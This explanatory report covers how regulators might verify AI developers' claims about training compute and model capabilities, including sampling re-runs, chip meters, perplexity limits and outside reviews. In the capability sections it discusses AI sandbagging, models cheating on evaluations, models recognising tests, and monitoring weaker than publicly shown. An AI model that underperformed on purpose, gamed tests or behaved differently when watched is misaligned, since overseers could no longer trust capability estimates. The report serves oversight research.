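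The verifier also has to confirm that the 30 million chip-hours in the first row went to answering users. Scher and Thiergart consider this a hard problem when a government is determined to cheat. A regulator could compare the register with other business records, such as the number of questions customers paid for. This would catch large discrepancies, but probably not one of 1 percent.

### Re-running work and metering chips

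A verifier can test a developer's training records by repeating some of the work. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used between copies. The verifier picks two consecutive copies, trains the earlier one on the same data and checks whether the result matches the later one.

Repeating a random sample of intervals takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. If the developer of the example model had divided its run into 10,000 equal intervals, each would take 2,160 chip-hours to repeat. Sixty random intervals would take about 130,000 chip-hours, or 0.6 percent of the run. If 5 percent of the recorded intervals were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time.

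Ansari says the full versions of this method still need research. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting records designed to pass a partial re-run is an open problem. The verifier also needs the developer's code, data and model, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Rival governments would therefore want a computing centre that both trusted, but no such centre exists.

As a simpler first step, a regulator could ask a developer that claimed 13 percent utilisation to run the same training code on the same chips for an hour while officials watched. If each chip processed about 257 tokens per second, the claim would be hard to defend. The test would have to use most of the original cluster, because utilisation often falls as more chips work together, and the developer would lose an hour or two of cluster time.

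In the most ambitious proposals, the chips would report their own activity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track its operations. According to Ansari, Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, so they do little to stop an owner from altering the readings. They could still help a regulator that deals with cooperative companies.

Tamper-resistant meters are further away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. These could also fit existing data centres, though the strongest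 versions would need redesigned equipment. Power meters would be easier to install, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone constrain the amount of computation only weakly.

Even a perfect meter would not settle which operations count toward the reported total. It would record 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the run declared at 1.0 × 10²⁵, and the developer would still have to show which operations it could exclude.

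### Runs that nobody declared

Confirming that a declared run used the compute its developer reported does not rule out undeclared runs. To rule those out, according to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to account for the use of every known data centre and establish that there are no large unknown ones.

Both matter for threshold laws, under which the developers most in need of checking may have filed nothing. A regulator could start with chip ownership to list the companies that could have crossed a threshold. About 800 chips like those in the example, running for a year at 40 percent utilisation, would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The US state laws set theirs at 10²⁶, which would take about 8,000 chips. The European list would therefore be much longer, and most companies on it would be using their chips for other work.

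Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding unknown data centres is the hardest part of verification, and that it gets harder when regulators care about smaller amounts of compute. They report that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts. By Epoch AI's method for estimating power, 10,000 H100 chips and their supporting equipment draw about 14 megawatts, so the site in the worked example would be only slightly above that limit. Epoch AI's own search, which concentrated on large and visible sites, found facilities that hold 15 percent of the leading chips.

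The people who work on an undeclared run may be the best source of information about it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as simple, familiar and close to ready, and neither needs new hardware. How well they work depends on how many employees know about the run and how loyal those employees are to the company. An engineer who knows that a large run took place, but not whether it passed 10²⁵ FLOP, can still tell a regulator which company's records to request.

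## Checking reported capabilities

An auditor can work out the final cost of a contractor's finished job by adding up the invoices and wages. No similar calculation gives a model's capabilities, because what a model achieves depends on how people use it. Two honest testers can therefore report very different scores for the same model.

### Why there is no final figure

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3 percent. Both scores are true. The standard score is better for comparing models, because every model is tested under the same conditions, but a regulator asking what this model can do would want the higher one. If a law imposed duties on models scoring above 80 percent, the developer could avoid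 them by choosing the standard set-up.

A reported success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time, so a developer could truthfully report either number.

A regulator wants to know the best result that anyone with access could get from the model:

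capability = highest score over all methods of elicitation

Each test uses one method, so its score is normally at or below the highest score the model could get with any method. (Luck or exposure to the test answers in training can push a score above that maximum.) An auditor who gets a higher score than the developer has shown that the developer's figure is too low. A matching score is only weak evidence that the figure is accurate, because a third tester might still do better.

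### Four causes of a low score

A developer's records may contain a low score for any of these reasons:

| Cause | What the developer believes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The score is about right, or it does not know | A higher score with better prompts, tools or more attempts |
| Unsuitable test | The score is about right, or it does not know | Better results on other tests of the same skill |
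| A model that performs below its ability | The score is about right | Signs in its reasoning, or a jump in its score after brief further training |
| False report | The true score is higher | Higher scores in the developer's own files |

Only the last is always understatement, though weak elicitation can be too if the developer expected more testing to raise the score.

A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

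Small tests are also imprecise. A score of 50 percent on 38 tasks has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so an outside tester who used only 38 tasks could not confirm that a developer had understated a score by ten points.

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model performs below its ability on a test. A developer can cause this deliberately by training the model to fail certain questions. It can also happen without the developer's knowledge, in which case the developer may report a low score in good faith.

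Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which a second AI system reviewed that reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also found many cases of cheating, which can inflate scores. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave further assurance that the results were not misleading, although a dishonest developer could have answered falsely.

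This check may become less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the main methods of auditing models to get worse and models to recognise more often when they are being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests a more direct check, in which auditors could briefly train a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. If training on a handful of examples raised a score from 35 to 80 percent, the model probably had most of the skill already. Auditors would need permission to train the model, which is more access than an ordinary customer has.

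### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

The closest real cases involve Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports differ from regulatory filings, but Anthropic has let METR compare some of them with private material.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

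The August report raised a harder problem, because the figure was close to a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

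In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

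METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording placed the company firmly below the threshold of two and left out the uncertainty. It did not clearly report a figure lower than the one it believed, since its private estimate was also below two. But if the true value could be 10 percent above or below 1.97, the range runs from about 1.8 to 2.2, and the data could not show which side of the threshold the company was on.

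METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When they included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

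The figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Scores that are too low in one year make the next year's progress look faster. Suppose a model's true score was 140, its developer reported 134, and a model released a year later scored 150. If scores had previously risen by 8 points a year, progress would appear to have doubled to 16 points, when the true gain was only 10. Weak elicitation can therefore help a developer stay below a capability threshold and later push it over an acceleration threshold.

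In early November, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This partly answers METR. Anthropic accepted that the threshold applied without conceding that its July models had crossed it. The two positions are compatible because the policy counts expected progress.

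Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the private version that Anthropic had left out of the public one suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

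That conclusion depends on a capability estimate. If weak elicitation had made the models look less capable than they were, the main reason for thinking the risk was low would be weaker.

### Error, caution and intent

The miscounted survey answer looks like an error. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" could reflect caution, since a cautious scientist may wait for strong evidence before announcing that a threshold has been crossed. But a cautious safety officer may announce it as soon as it becomes plausible. Anthropic's August wording fits the first kind of caution, and its November filing fits the second.

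Some of the evidence is missing for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is real, but outsiders cannot check how much of the redacted material it applies to.

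None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic reported a figure they believed was false. The company also gave METR the documents that revealed the differences, which a company determined to deceive probably would not have done.

All three discrepancies made the public account more reassuring than the evidence behind it. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all three would make the account more reassuring one time in eight, which is too often for the pattern to prove a bias. The reviewers were also looking for overly optimistic claims, so they were more likely to find mistakes of that kind. All three cases come from a single company that agreed to unusually close review, so they are weak evidence about developers that refuse it.

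### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the measure of ability. Pachocki (2026) had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

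A language model predicts one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

loss = average of −log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

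Perplexity is closer to an audited cost than a test score is, because an auditor with the model and the text can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer without searching for better prompts or tools. However, it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised the measure as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the details. The first drawback is that models with much the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as Anthropic's index shows for four OpenAI models:

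| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

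Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training to worsen the loss without making the model worse. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the second objection. A developer could build a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

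A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.66, the limit is 0.68, and one token in 200 contains a Z. The developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of about one in 22,000, which is a loss of 10 on each. The average becomes

0.995 × 0.66 + 0.005 × 10 ≈ 0.71

The model now appears to be within the limit and is about as useful as before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times the earlier rate. At that rate, the change would hide about three and a half months of progress.

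An auditor could catch this trick by looking at which tokens the model predicts badly. Other changes are harder to classify. Larsen and colleagues ask whether it would count as gaming if a company trained its model for a different objective or divided text into tokens in an unusual way. Either change would be a form of avoidance rather than understatement in the usual sense, because the loss figure would be accurate but a worse guide to what the model can do.

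Even honest companies' reported losses may not be comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.57. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

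### What a binding limit would do to the figures

OpenAI published its loss figures when no limit depended on them, and commercial pressure favours claims of high ability. If a binding limit depended on them, a developer could gain by reporting a higher loss, which would make its model look less capable. This bias would be strongest near the limit, as it is for compute thresholds.

However, rivals would matter more than they do under a compute threshold, because stopping at a limit costs a company much more if its rivals carry on. Suppose the penalty for evading the limit is $1.5 billion, and a pause would cost a developer $200 million if every company paused and $1 billion if the others did not. To deter the developer, the chance of detection would have to exceed 13 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would therefore have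 more reason to cheat itself, restoring some of the competitive pressure that leads contractors to bid low.

To detect cheating, a regulator might look for a loss that stopped falling just above the limit while other test scores kept rising. But honest developers would produce the same pattern if they moved their effort to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best models regardless of perplexity. If that applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so continued progress at half speed would not be a sign of cheating.

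In addition to the loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they depend more on elicitation and judgement. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit. They expect that others would notice the worst gaming and improve the standard, provided a reasonable third party applied it, but Pachocki's proposal does not name a third party.

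### What verification would need

Some of the checks that would make capability estimates more reliable already exist:

| Need | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside testers with full access to the model | Partly: some companies grant wide access, and the European Commission can demand it |
| A minimum standard of elicitation | No detailed binding standard |
| Tests repeated after release | Yes, for public models, though mostly voluntary |
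| Records of how the company uses its own models | Partly: Anthropic publishes some measurements |
| Protection for whistleblowers | In some places, including California |
| Publication of what a company withheld | Partly: reviewers may reveal that evidence is missing, but not what it was |

Outside testing often relies heavily on the developer. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its employees. METR ran few tests of its own and had ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

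Testers could repeat a random sample of the developer's scores. If 11 of the 212 were false, repeating 40 would catch at least one false score about 90 percent of the time. Testers should use the developer's own set-up to detect false reports and a better one to detect weak elicitation.

Outside evaluators have gained more access to AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment in early 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. The Commission can inspect models without the developer's consent, though it has had these powers for only four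 months.

A minimum standard of elicitation could require developers to report how a model's score changes with the effort put into testing it. Suppose two models each score 35 percent when the tester spends $1 on each task. The first scores 48 percent at $10 and 60 percent at $100, while the second scores 57 and 58 percent. The first would probably improve with more spending, but the second has almost levelled off. A regulator who saw only the scores at $1 could not tell the two models apart.

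Repeated tests matter because users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The later evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 supported Anthropic's conclusion, but it could have contradicted it. Outsiders can repeat tests only on models they can access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford warning that companies have stronger models they have not released.

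A company's own use of such a model may be the best evidence of what it can do, because the company wants good results from it. If a developer reports that a model cannot complete long research tasks, but its logs record staff routinely giving the model week-long projects and using the results, the report probably understates what the model can do. Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A regulator would need the underlying records and a way to confirm that they were complete.

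Whistleblowers can reveal what the developer believed, which the logs may not show. An engineer may know that a team tested a model in two ways, got 35 and 80 percent, and filed only the lower score. But California's protection against retaliation and the AI Office's reporting channel are of little use if the employee does not realise that the regulator should have received the higher score. This is another reason to set a clear standard for elicitation.

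The terms for publishing outside reviews vary. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review of its misalignment claims, but made no redactions. In November, it redacted most of the key evidence about acceleration, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Publishing everything could help competitors, but a regulator could read the full version in confidence and confirm whether the public summary was fair. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.
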